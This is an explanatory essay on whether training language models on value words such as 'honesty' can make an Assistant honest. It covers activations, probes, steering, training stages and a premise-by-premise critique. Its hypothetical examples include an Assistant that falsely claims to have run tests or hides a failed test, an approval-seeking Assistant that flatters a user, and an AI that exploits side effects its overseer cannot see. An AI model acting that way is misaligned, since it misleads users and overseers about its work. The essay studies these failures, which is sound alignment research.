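# Value words as pointers to concepts a language model has already learned

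## How a language model represents a word and how training changes the model

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build assistants on such models want them to have traits such as honesty, kindness and fairness. One argument in AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to behave as people intend, is that developers can use the ordinary names for these traits, or value words, to help teach them to a model. Before a developer tries to make a model honest, the model has already processed the word "honesty" in a vast number of novels, court reports and forum arguments, and has formed some internal representation of what the word stands for. Training the model on sentences that contain the word should then act on that representation, and through it on the model's behaviour. Developers would not need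 to define honesty from scratch, because the word would point to a concept the model has already learned.

Because these claims are about the inside of the model, judging them requires some knowledge of how a model processes a word and what training changes.

### From the word to a prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. "Honesty" may be one token, or two such as "hon" and "esty", depending on the tokenizer. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a table of numbers, and that row is the token's embedding. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) uses an example table with about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers each. Rows in larger models have several thousand numbers. A token gets the same row in every sentence, so its embedding can capture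 at most what the token means out of context.

Context comes in afterwards, through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta that researchers often study). At each token's position the model keeps a running list of numbers that begins as the embedding, and each layer adds to that list twice. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, the layer's attention part looks back over the current and earlier positions, weights them, and adds in a mixture of the information it finds there. The feed-forward part then works on each position separately and adds its own result. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts this in one line:

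$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the list of numbers, called activations, at one position after layer $\ell$. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by another large table to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the scores into the model's probabilities for the next token, which add up to 1.

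The word "honesty" can mean a virtue or a garden plant with purple flowers. Its embedding is the same in "The judge praised the witness for her honesty" and "Along the wall she planted foxgloves and honesty". A few layers later, attention has brought in information from "judge" and "witness" in the first sentence and from "planted" and "foxgloves" in the second, so the activations at the word differ and the model can predict different continuations. Because the embedding doesn't distinguish the two meanings, a better candidate for the concept of honesty is a representation in a wider sense, meaning a pattern in the activations that carries information about honesty and that later layers can use. If a model has such a pattern, it should also appear when a character in a story admits to breaking a vase, even if the word "honesty" is never used.

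Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so in "Honesty is the best policy", the words "the best policy" don't affect the activations at "Honesty". To get the model's representation of a whole text, researchers therefore usually read the activations at its last token. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared this with pooling over all the tokens. In each of the three models studied, the last token was better for separating true statements from false ones and positive reviews from negative ones.

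### Directions, probes and steering

A list of several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and much interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space. The idea goes back to early word embeddings. Ferrando and colleagues give the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and adding the vector for "France" gives a point close to "Paris". On this view, the further a text's activations extend along a concept's direction, the more strongly the text involves that concept. This view remains a hypothesis. Models may also encode more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the directions cannot all be at right angles to one another.

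The usual way to find a direction is simple. Collect a few hundred honest answers to some questions and a few hundred dishonest answers to the same questions. Run the model over all of them and record the activations at one layer, at the last token. Average the honest ones, average the dishonest ones, and subtract:

$$\Delta\mu = \mu_{\text{honest}} - \mu_{\text{dishonest}}$$

Projecting a new text's activations onto this direction gives the text a score. The projection multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) apply this method to values in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They have a model write responses that support a value and responses that oppose it, take the difference between the two sets' average activations at every layer, and keep the layer whose direction changes the model's behaviour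 most. The direction captures whatever separates the two sets, so if the honest answers are also longer, it partly reflects length.

One use of labeled activations is to train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell from the activations alone whether the text is honest. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain that information, but the model may not use it. Ferrando and colleagues are explicit that an accurate probe establishes only a correlation. For example, while a model works out a sum, its activations might encode British or American spelling at every layer, even though the sum doesn't depend on it. The probe may also have learned the task by itself instead of relying on what the model had already learned, so careful researchers train a second probe on scrambled labels and check how well it does.

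The other thing to do is to intervene. In a steering test the researcher adds the direction to the activations while the model is running, or removes it, and watches the output. Sadeghi and Becker use the form

$$h' = h + a\,\lVert h\rVert\,w$$

where $w$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, and $a$ sets how hard to push. To remove a direction, one subtracts from $h$ its projection onto $w$. If behaviour shifts in the expected way, the direction has a causal role, and this is the sense in which steering shows that the model uses the information. Adding and removing are not quite equal as evidence, though. An effect from adding shows that later layers respond to the direction when someone puts it there. If removing it makes a behaviour disappear, that is better evidence that the model was relying on it in the ordinary course of things. And since any hard enough push changes something, the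 size of the push has to be under control. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions at a fixed side effect, measured as the average change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences.

In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, Sadeghi and Becker found that the direction that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed it, for both truthfulness and sentiment. The two directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept that they tried. Directions closer to the plain difference of averages steered the models better, though for sentiment an intermediate direction sometimes worked better than the difference itself.

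For example, suppose activations consisted of only two numbers, A and B. Honest texts average 2 higher than dishonest ones on A and 1 higher on B. Within each group, A and B vary independently, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The difference between the group averages is (2, 1), which points mostly along A. The best linear detector divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives weights of (0.5, 4), almost wholly along B, because B is the more reliable sign. A push along (2, 1) moves an activation from where the dishonest texts lie to where the honest ones lie, but a push along B alone does not, because it leaves A unchanged.

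A researcher with an excellent honesty detector may not have found what makes the model honest. A successful steering test isn't conclusive either, because a direction that can change the model's answers may play little part when no one is steering the model. These limits matter because the argument about value words depends on the model using the same representation when it processes text about honesty and when it writes its own answers.

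### The stages of training

Steering changes activations, which exist only while the model is processing a text, and its effect ends when the researcher stops steering. Training makes lasting changes to the weights, which are the numbers stored in the embedding table and the layers.

Language models are trained in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for the Olmo 3 models, which come from the Allen Institute for AI and several universities. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model's only task is to predict the next token in up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. This produces a base model, which continues the text it is given, whether or not the continuation answers a question. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of the RLHF Book, a base model given the question "What is the capital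 of France?" continues with more quiz questions, about the capitals of Germany and Italy.

Midtraining follows pretraining. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, less than 2 percent of the amount in its pretraining. The term has no settled meaning. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes more specialised text with general text. This phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The specialised text is most often code and mathematics. In work on values, it is usually synthetic documents that another language model writes to a developer's instructions.

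Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model on conversations that contain good responses. These conversations have a fixed format, in which special markers separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) stress that the Assistant is a character whose turns the model writes, much as a novelist writes dialogue, and not the model itself. The last methods work on whole responses. For Olmo 3, these are preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In preference tuning, the model learns from pairs of a better and a worse response. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

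### Demonstrations and value documents

A developer who wants an honest Assistant can write two kinds of training text. A demonstration shows the conduct. For example, a user asks the Assistant whether it ran the tests before it declared a program finished, and the Assistant answers, "No. I read the code through but didn't run the tests, so there may be errors I missed." This exchange doesn't use the word "honesty". A value document describes the conduct: "The Assistant is honest. When it has not checked something it says so, even if the user was hoping for another answer."

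Real value documents are much longer than that. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published one that it calls a constitution and describes as a crucial part of how it trains them. One section sets out the standards of honesty that Anthropic wants Claude to hold.

Different as they look, the two sorts of text usually go through the same training procedure. At each token the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, adds up how surprising those tokens were:

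$$L = -\sum_{t} m_t \,\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $m_t$ is 1 if the token counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise. If the model gives "honest" a probability of 0.02 after "The Assistant is", that token contributes 3.9 to the loss, whereas at a probability of 0.2 it would contribute 1.6. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the total loss.

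Training on value documents and training on demonstrations differ in $m_t$, which determines whether a token counts toward the loss. In a value document every token normally counts, as in pretraining. In a demonstration the developer usually sets $m_t$ to 0 for the user's words, so that the model learns to produce responses rather than to imitate users. According to the RLHF Book, fine-tuning also typically changes the weights in steps 10 to 100 times smaller than pretraining does. But the loss is the same, which is why the names for these methods overlap. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which trains a model on documents about compassion, calls its method midtraining and adds that it is mechanically equivalent to what others call synthetic document fine-tuning. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning are exceptions, since they compare or score whole responses instead of training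 the model to predict a fixed text.

The format of training data can also vary separately from its content. Marks and colleagues favour midtraining on stories in which AI systems behave admirably. Such a story is a document, but it may demonstrate honesty without ever naming it, while a chat response can explain at length why honesty matters. An experiment that compares value documents with chat demonstrations therefore often changes both the format and whether the value is explained or demonstrated.

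Training on the demonstration lowers the loss on the Assistant's own words in the kind of situation where the developer wants honesty, so the model becomes more likely to write an honest answer there. Training on the value document instead lowers the loss on a third-person description of the Assistant. A model could learn to predict "honest" after "The Assistant is" and still have the Assistant falsely claim that it ran the tests. The document changes that answer only if what the model learned about the description also affects the computation that writes the Assistant's turns, which a lower loss on the document does not guarantee.

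## The argument, premise by premise

### Examples that fit two concepts

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 2,000 conversations in which the Assistant answers honestly and a human rater approves of the answer. The conversations fit the instruction "be honest", but they fit "say what the rater approves of" equally well. This is called underspecification, which means that the training data fit several concepts and so don't determine which one the model learns. The difference appears when a user who has put her savings into a bad business plan asks what the Assistant thinks of it. An Assistant that has learned to be honest points out the flaws, while one that has learned to seek approval praises the plan.

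Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows why more conversations of the same kind don't help. Write $H$ for "be honest", $A$ for "say what the rater approves of", and $d_1$ to $d_n$ for the examples. If the examples are independent of one another given the concept, then

$$\frac{P(H\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(A\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}=\frac{P(H)}{P(A)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(d_i\mid H)}{P(d_i\mid A)}$$

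The first fraction on the right is the prior odds between the two concepts, before any examples. Each fraction in the product is a likelihood ratio, which compares how strongly the two concepts predict one example. When both predict the Assistant's answer equally well, the ratio is 1. If the odds start at 1 to 3 against honesty, they stay at 1 to 3 after any number of such examples.

A single conversation about the bad business plan could shift the odds more. If the frank answer has a probability of 0.9 under honesty and 0.1 under approval-seeking, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the odds of honesty over approval-seeking rise from 1:3 to 3:1. But raters make mistakes. If they approved of a flattering falsehood in three of the conversations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/9, the odds would fall from 1:3 to 1:2,187. A larger data set from the same raters would contain more of these mistakes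 and lower the odds further.

Bayesian updating is only an analogy for training a neural network. The prior odds stand for whatever makes one concept easier for training to reach than the other. Researchers do reason about generalisation this way, though. Marks and colleagues treat each training response as evidence about what sort of character would give it. The problem is also current. *A Case for Model Persona Research*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, lists underspecified training signals among the conditions under which the Center wants to keep models from generalising badly.

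Adding examples in which honesty and approval diverge helps only with the cases somebody has thought of, and only if the rater can tell honest answers from dishonest ones. If the Assistant falsely claims to have run the tests and the rater can't check, she will probably approve. The problem also affects values other than honesty. As de Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, people care about much more than they can demonstrate through their actions, so an AI that learns from behaviour has to predict the rest of their values from a limited sample.

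### What a name could add

A sentence that names the concept could supply evidence that the demonstrations lack. Suppose "The Assistant is honest, even when the user would rather hear something else" is eight times as likely to appear in a description of an honest Assistant as in a description of an approval-seeking one. The sentence would then move the odds that the Assistant is honest rather than approval-seeking from 1:3 to 8:3. The ratio is no higher than eight because a company whose Assistant flatters people might well describe it as honest too. A thousand copies of the sentence wouldn't multiply the odds by eight a thousand times, since copies aren't independent evidence.

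Suppose the model has 32,768 concepts and the developer might mean any of them. Each answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the field supplies one bit of information, so identifying one concept takes 15 bits, since $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. Building the concept from nothing would take far more information. A rule of conduct that determines which of two answers to give in each of 1,000 unrelated situations is one of $2^{1000}$ possible rules, so specifying it takes 1,000 bits. If the model already has a concept that determines all 1,000 answers, the developer has to supply only the 15 bits that identify it.

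Both numbers are idealised. Naming honesty takes fewer bits if it is a likely candidate, such as three bits if its prior probability is 1 in 8. More importantly, the 15 bits identify a concept but don't specify what the model should do with it. "The Assistant is honest" and "The salesman only pretended to be honest" both name honesty, but only the first describes someone honest.

*Natural language alignment* (2023), a forum post, makes the information argument for advanced AI systems. It imagines giving a system with close to human-level general intelligence a collection of alignment research and a simple command to be aligned in the sense the researchers were trying to get at. According to the post, almost every conventional AI safety researcher who heard the idea objected that such a command couldn't contain enough information. The post replies that it doesn't have to, because most of the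 information comes from the text the system has learned from and from its own reasoning, and the command only has to prompt the system to use them. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2022), an academic version of the argument, makes the stronger claim that communication in natural language is necessary for robust value alignment.

Herd (2024), in *Goals selected from learned knowledge*, compares the developer to someone who has to explain kindness to an alien. If they share no language, the person can only show the alien many examples of people helping one another, and the alien may settle on a related but wrong concept, such as charity with a negative connotation. If the alien knows some English, the word "kindness" and a few more words will probably get closer. More generally, Herd proposes letting a system learn concepts by whatever method works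 best and then selecting its goals from among them, instead of constructing a goal out of rewards. He expects concepts learned through prediction to be richer than those learned from rewards, because each observation corrects a prediction with many parts, while a reward is a single number.

Anthropic relies on something like this when it writes about Claude. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude's Constitutional Structure*, the company says it describes Claude with words such as "virtue" and "wisdom" because it expects Claude to reason in human concepts by default, since Claude learned from text that people wrote. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) explains "good values" as genuine care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than as a fixed list of correct values. That explanation is useful only to a reader that already has some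 idea of care and wisdom.

### The five premises

Even if a model has learned what "honesty" means, the conclusion that training on the word will make the Assistant honest depends on five premises.

1. The word activates one fairly unified representation in the model.
2. That representation is of the value the developer intends.
3. Training on sentences that contain the word changes what this representation connects to.
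4. The model uses the same representation when it acts, and applies it to the Assistant.
5. The change is strong enough to govern behaviour in new situations and to survive further training.

Without a unified representation, the developer can't tell what the training will act on. People use "honest" for witnesses who tell the truth, traders who don't cheat and friends who are blunt about a haircut, and also begin sentences with "to be honest". If the model handles these uses separately, documents about an honest Assistant might make the Assistant blunter, or make it write "to be honest" more often, without making it more truthful.

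A unified representation can still represent the wrong thing. Many people would call a man honest even if he praises an ugly present, so a developer who uses the word "honest" to rule out all white lies would be pointing to a concept that permits them. Byrnes (2023), in *Plan for mediocre alignment*, considers a more basic mismatch. In his plan for a hypothetical brain-like AI that learns by reinforcement, the developer looks for the activity inside the system that represents human flourishing and strengthens its link to the system's motivation. Byrnes himself objects that the activity the developer finds might instead represent a person saying the words "human flourishing". At the end of 2025, in *My AGI safety research*, he still counted the plan as one of "two sketchy plans" for alignment.

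A similar worry applies to ordinary text. People call someone honest when he seems honest to them, and nobody calls an undetected liar a liar, so a model might learn the concept "regarded as honest" instead. But text also contains a good deal of evidence that being honest and being regarded as honest differ. Novelists tell readers what a liar is hiding, and court reporters write about trusted accountants who had stolen for years. The developer's 2,000 conversations contained no cases where the two differed. This seems to be the best reason to think that a value word can add something that more demonstrations of the same kind cannot.

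The premise about training fails if the model can reduce its loss without using the concept. A model could learn that "honest" follows "The Assistant is" simply as a sequence of tokens, much as a person can memorise a line of a song in a language she doesn't speak. It would then complete that sentence reliably, but training wouldn't have made a paraphrase such as "You can believe what the Assistant tells you" any more probable.

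The argument depends most on the premise that the model acts on the same representation. Suppose the model has a good concept of honesty, which it uses to follow novels and answer questions about ethics, but the Assistant's answers come from a separate set of habits learned from demonstrations and rewards. Value documents would then improve what the model writes about honesty without changing the Assistant's conduct. A developer who tested the model by asking it to define honesty, or to pick out the honest character in a story, would not notice the problem. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams written for people are valid tests of a language model only if the model misunderstands concepts in the ways that people do. Otherwise a model can answer the exam questions correctly without understanding the concepts.

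Self-attribution is a further step, because a model might use one representation both to read about honesty and to write honest behaviour, yet not apply it to the Assistant. Training would then make the model's fictional witnesses more convincingly honest and might make it better at spotting lies in emails, but the Assistant would still claim to have run tests it hadn't run.

Even a real change in the Assistant may be too small or too short-lived. The Assistant might admit in a brief chat that it skipped the tests, yet hide a failed test at the end of a six-hour programming job, a situation unlike anything in the documents. Later reinforcement learning that rewards finished programs could also weaken the change. A commenter on *Natural language alignment* describes another problem for systems in which a language model is only one part and other parts do the planning. If the parts are combined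 in the obvious way, some may end up finding plans that the language model rates highly but nobody wanted.

Because the argument needs all five premises, moderate doubts about each add up. If each has an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. That calculation treats the premises as either true or false, but most of them can hold to a degree. For example, a developer could get a somewhat more honest Assistant from a representation that only partly matches the intended value.

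### Three senses of "pointer"

The word "pointer" can obscure how much the premise about acting adds. Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, noticed that people discussing an earlier post on pointers had several related problems in mind and disagreed about which was the main one. For value words, we need to distinguish three relations.

A word points to a representation when reading the word activates that representation. A representation points to something in the world when it refers to that thing, as a person's idea of happiness refers to the happiness of actual people. LessWrong's short definition of the pointers problem gives the example of an agent whose model of the world contains a chair, and the model is useful only if some function maps that chair to the chair in the room. A goal points to something in the world when it is about that thing, as when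 somebody wants other people to be happy and acts accordingly.

An agent can understand a value word and know what it refers to without having the corresponding goal. An alien could talk with people about human happiness for so long that it agrees with them on every case. The English word "happiness" would then activate the right idea in the alien's mind, and that idea would refer to the right thing in the world. The alien may still not care whether any human is happy, and it could even use its understanding to make people miserable more efficiently.

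An AI could be in the same position. Suppose a developer trains one to maximise how often she presses a button, and promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what she means by the request, including that the generator should be safe. But it would still have no reason to avoid a side effect she is unlikely to notice until after she presses the button.

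How to give the alien the goal depends on the alien. If it already obeys every command it understands, a precise English sentence is enough. If it learns from reward and punishment, a few labelled examples might be enough, and there could be aliens that change only under brain surgery. A base model continues a liar's speech as readily as an honest person's, so it is not like the obedient alien. But training the model on a sentence changes its weights, which does more than just tell it something.

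Herd distinguishes between suggesting a goal and setting one directly. A parent who tells a child that hitting people is bad is making what he calls a "goal suggestion", because she can't set how much the child will care. Someone who edits a network so that the concept of hitting people leads straight to a strong expectation of punishment has set the goal directly. Training on value documents falls somewhere between the two, because it changes the network but the developer doesn't choose which connections change.

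The existing arguments therefore offer less support than they might appear to. Herd and Byrnes both favour a direct link between a concept and the system's motivation, and Herd excludes Anthropic's earlier method, constitutional AI, from his category because it applies its written principles through reinforcement learning. *Natural language alignment* relies on a command, and mentions reinforcement learning from AI feedback as the closest existing work. They all give reasons to think that a trained system has good concepts and that words can pick them out, but none explains how learning to predict sentences about a value would turn the concept into a goal.

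### Concepts that are vague or refer to nothing

Other writers doubt that the concepts themselves are good enough. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, models a person as an agent who chooses actions to maximise the expected value of a utility function $u(X)$, where $X$ stands for the variables in that person's model of the world. Most of these variables are latent, meaning the person infers them rather than observes them. She sees light and infers a tree, or sees a smile and infers that somebody is happy. She values the happiness itself, including that of people she will never meet.

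Suppose an AI shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank them. In one world a genocide is taking place, but the pictures don't show it, so she ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. If she sees mass graves, probably in a news broadcast, and ranks that world low, the AI may learn that she wants genocides kept out of the news. Her rating depends on $E[u(X)\mid o]$, the utility she expects given her observations $o$. Two worlds that look the same to her get the same rating, however different $u(X)$ is in each. *The Pointers Problem Distilled* concludes that an AI that relies only on human feedback will treat suffering as acceptable as long as no human can see it.

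This part of Wentworth's argument helps the case for value words. It returns to the problem of distinguishing the honest answer from the approved one, and explains why the rater's verdicts can't solve it by themselves. The word "honesty" at least refers to something beyond what the rater can see. But the rest of the argument counts against relying on words. A person may value the happiness of ghosts, which don't exist, and she wants the ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. An AI that adopts her model of the world will make her mistakes, but if it uses a better model, the thing she values may not be defined in that model.

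How serious this is depends on the value. Wentworth thinks that a concept such as "tree" corresponds to a pattern in the world that even an alien would recognise, because knowing about one tree helps to predict others. Honesty seems more like a tree than a ghost, because people do assert things they believe to be false, and knowing who does so helps to predict what they will say next. It is less clear whether dignity or flourishing corresponds to such a pattern.

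*The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024), another forum post, discusses concepts that refer to something, but only vaguely. Its example is an 18th-century altruist who is deciding whether to eat meat and asks whether animals have souls. A plain yes or no could mislead him, but he does care about something, perhaps whether animals can suffer. The post argues that models have concepts like this too, because a model learns a concept only as precisely as its training objective requires. If a developer makes such a concept a model's goal, the model will probably do the right things for a while. But as the model learns finer distinctions, the concept can develop in several directions, and the original goal doesn't determine which.

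Honesty could easily split in this way. A model's concept of honesty might not distinguish between never stating a falsehood and never trying to leave someone with a false belief, since the two go together in most text. The difference matters once the model can mislead people with carefully chosen truths. A value document that just uses the word "honest" is compatible with both meanings, so it still has the underspecification that the word was supposed to remove. A developer can add that misleading people with true statements is dishonest, but that again covers only the distinctions she has thought of.

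A commenter on *The Pointer Resolution Problem* replies that language models are unusually well suited to this problem because their picture of the world developed to work out what people mean and what they will say next. Even if "soul" is a confused concept, the model has learned what people believe about souls, as it has learned what they believe about vampires. This is a good answer to the objection that the model won't understand the word. It is a less complete answer to the objection that the word is vague, because knowing everything about how people use a word doesn't settle the cases their usage leaves open. The post itself suggests training on the target throughout, so that the concept becomes more precise as the model becomes more capable. Herd also accepts that a network's concepts may shift in meaning if any part of it keeps learning, and he sees this as a reason for people to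 keep the ability to correct the system.

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts that "helpful" and "harmless" are real concepts in a language model and that developers can select for them fairly easily by giving some examples. He rejects the hope that a model could absorb what people mean by "good" and that a few dozen fine-tuning examples could then point the model to it, because he doesn't believe there is a simple concept of the good, at least for his own values. When other people think they have found one, he writes, they mostly seem to leave out a large part of what he cares about.

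His other objection is that no pretraining text describes a kind superintelligence that actually existed, so a model on its way to superintelligence would have to extrapolate what a good Assistant would do with ideas that nobody has written about. Meanwhile, Bostock expects long reinforcement learning on programming and mathematics to distort the model's values, since people don't grow up that way. One commenter points out that people who found a way to become superintelligent would have no such examples to follow either. Another expects the motivations a developer strengthens during training to mostly persist. Much of Bostock's case is about superintelligence and the good as a whole. Honesty is a narrower standard, closer to the "helpful" and "harmless" that he accepts, so for present-day Assistants his stronger objection is the one about later reinforcement learning.

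## Whether a value word picks out one representation

The first two of the five premises are that the word "honesty" activates one fairly unified representation in the model, and that it represents the value the developer intends. Checking either premise requires some idea of what else the word could activate.

### Five candidates for "honesty"

At least five things could lie behind the word:

- Truth: the statement matches the facts, whatever the speaker thinks.
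- Sincerity: the speaker says what she believes.
- Candour: the speaker doesn't try to give anyone a false belief, by any means.
- Reputation: other people regard the speaker as honest.
- Usage: people would apply the word "honest" to the speaker or the statement.

Truth and sincerity differ whenever a speaker is wrong about the facts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the examples of a referee who is in no position to know the truth and a man who has all the information he needs but is too paranoid to draw the right conclusion. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) applies the same distinction to AI systems. It defines dishonesty as stating something the system "believes" to be false, and incompetence as stating a falsehood that the system assesses to be true. It adds that researchers have no working definition of a system's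 honesty when they can't tell what the system assesses to be true.

Four cases separate the candidates further. A pharmacist tells a customer that two drugs are safe together because the reference book she checked has a misprint. An Assistant that rewrote a program this morning is asked about testing and answers "All the tests passed yesterday", which is true. A guest praises a dinner he disliked. In Shakespeare's *Othello*, Iago says he saw Cassio wipe his beard with a handkerchief that Iago has just taken.

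| | Pharmacist's mistake | Assistant's misleading truth | Guest's white lie | Iago's lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails within the play |
| Sincerity | Passes | Passes | Fails | Iago fails; Shakespeare asserts nothing |
| Candour | Passes | Fails | Fails | Iago fails; Shakespeare deceives nobody |
| Reputation | Usually survives | Survives unless the user finds out | Usually survives | Iago's is excellent |
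| Usage | "An honest mistake" | Mostly no, with some dispute | The remark no, the guest often yes | Othello says yes, the audience says no |

No two rows agree in every column. Truth and sincerity differ only on the mistake, and sincerity and candour only on the misleading truth, so a data set without either case can't be used to distinguish the three. A developer who wants an honest Assistant presumably wants sincerity and candour. She would also like truth, but correcting an Assistant's mistakes requires improving its knowledge rather than its values.

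A model can learn from text how people use a value word, but text also shows where usage and conduct differ, as when Othello keeps calling Iago honest. So a capable model probably represents several of the five. Experiments are needed to determine which of them the word activates and whether they share anything.

### Teaching a model a word that doesn't exist

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested how much a single word vector can do. They took Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google, froze all its weights and added one new token to its vocabulary. Training could change only that token's embedding. They built 2,100 training examples from 700 ordinary questions. Each question ended with a request such as "Give me a blick answer" ("blick" stands in here for the new token), and each came with a reply $y^+$ that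 showed some concept, such as flattery, and a reply $y^-$ of the model's usual kind. Training then solved

$$\min_{e}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(x, y^{+}, y^{-};\, e, \theta)\big]$$

where $x$ is the question with its request, $e$ is the new embedding and $\theta$ is everything else in the model, which stays fixed. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls when $y^+$ becomes more probable, both in itself and relative to $y^-$. No example said what the word meant.

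After training, the researchers asked the model to explain the new word. They either asked for synonyms or asked twelve open questions, such as what blick responses are like, and had a stronger model condense the answers into one description. They then replaced the new word in the request with the synonym or description and checked whether the behaviour came back. This test, which they call plug-in evaluation, guards against explanations that sound right but don't reproduce the behaviour.

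The results below show how far each method moved the model from its usual behaviour (0 percent) towards the behaviour in the training data (100 percent). For flattery, a judge model rated the usual replies 1.6 out of 10 and the training replies 8.5, so 103 percent corresponds to a rating of about 8.7.

| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
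| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

Six of the seven words worked almost perfectly. Putting ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead worked far less well with this small model. Hewitt and colleagues also trained three words together, for short answers, answers with many numbers, and answers that a stronger model finds more probable. Requests that combined all three words scored 0.48 on a joint measure, against 0.39 for examples in the prompt. The model could therefore combine the new tokens somewhat as it combines ordinary words.

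Some of the synonyms are strange. In an early experiment with one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the new word, which the researchers considered a failure until they tested it. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe was "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model that had never seen the new token, fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Another is "unrivaled". Asking the model for "an unrivaled answer" closed a quarter of the gap for flattery.

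Part of the strangeness may come from the embeddings' starting points. The new embedding for short answers started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The one for wrong answers started from "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". Each trained word probably kept some of its starting meaning. If so, a model's account of what a word means to it mixes the concept with the word's history, and a model asked to define "honest" would likely give a similar mixture.

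The word for wrong answers bears on the second premise. Its training replies were deliberately incorrect, but the description that the researchers derived from the model's explanations called for random words or strings of characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. That description scored higher on wrongness than the training data did. Gibberish is wrong, but it is a different concept from a deliberate mistake, and the wrongness score couldn't distinguish them. A developer who measured only whether the Assistant's answers were honest could similarly mistake a nearby concept for honesty.

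This experiment shows that one word vector can select a complex behaviour using machinery the model already has, but it gives only limited support to the value-word argument. The word was always in the prompt, so the result shows what a model does while reading a word, not how training on sentences that contain the word changes the model when the word is absent. The vector was also optimised to produce the behaviour, whereas the embedding of "honest" comes from ordinary pretraining. Success doesn't imply a unified representation either, since one vector could trigger several unrelated processes that together look like flattery. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, the researchers' summary of the work, says that they can't yet characterise when a model will be able to describe what it has learned.

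### How researchers extract directions for truth and honesty

Work on this began in earnest in 2023, with two methods that address different rows of the table. In the first, researchers run a model on true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and on false counterparts, then look for a direction that separates the two. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), Azaria and Mitchell trained such classifiers in 2023, and Levinstein and Herrmann then found that the classifiers failed on negated versions of the same statements. Marks and Tegmark reported directions that carried over between topics and sentence structures.

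Such a direction might reflect wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this for Marks and Tegmark's directions by training a classifier only on the words of each statement, not the model's activations. This classifier and Marks and Tegmark's probes were both trained on statements about cities and their negations, then tested on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary. The wording classifier scored 0.50, which is chance, while the published probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on two Llama 2 models.

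The second method compares a model's activations under opposite instructions. *Representation Engineering* (2023), which looks for concepts in whole patterns of activation rather than in single neurons, used honesty as its detailed example and discussed truthfulness separately. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the version that later researchers have mostly used. Researchers tell the model, "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", or give it the same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "honest". They follow both instructions with the same reply but leave out its last few tokens, so that they record activations for "The blue whale is the..." before the statement becomes true or false. The two sets of activations then differ because of the role the model is playing.

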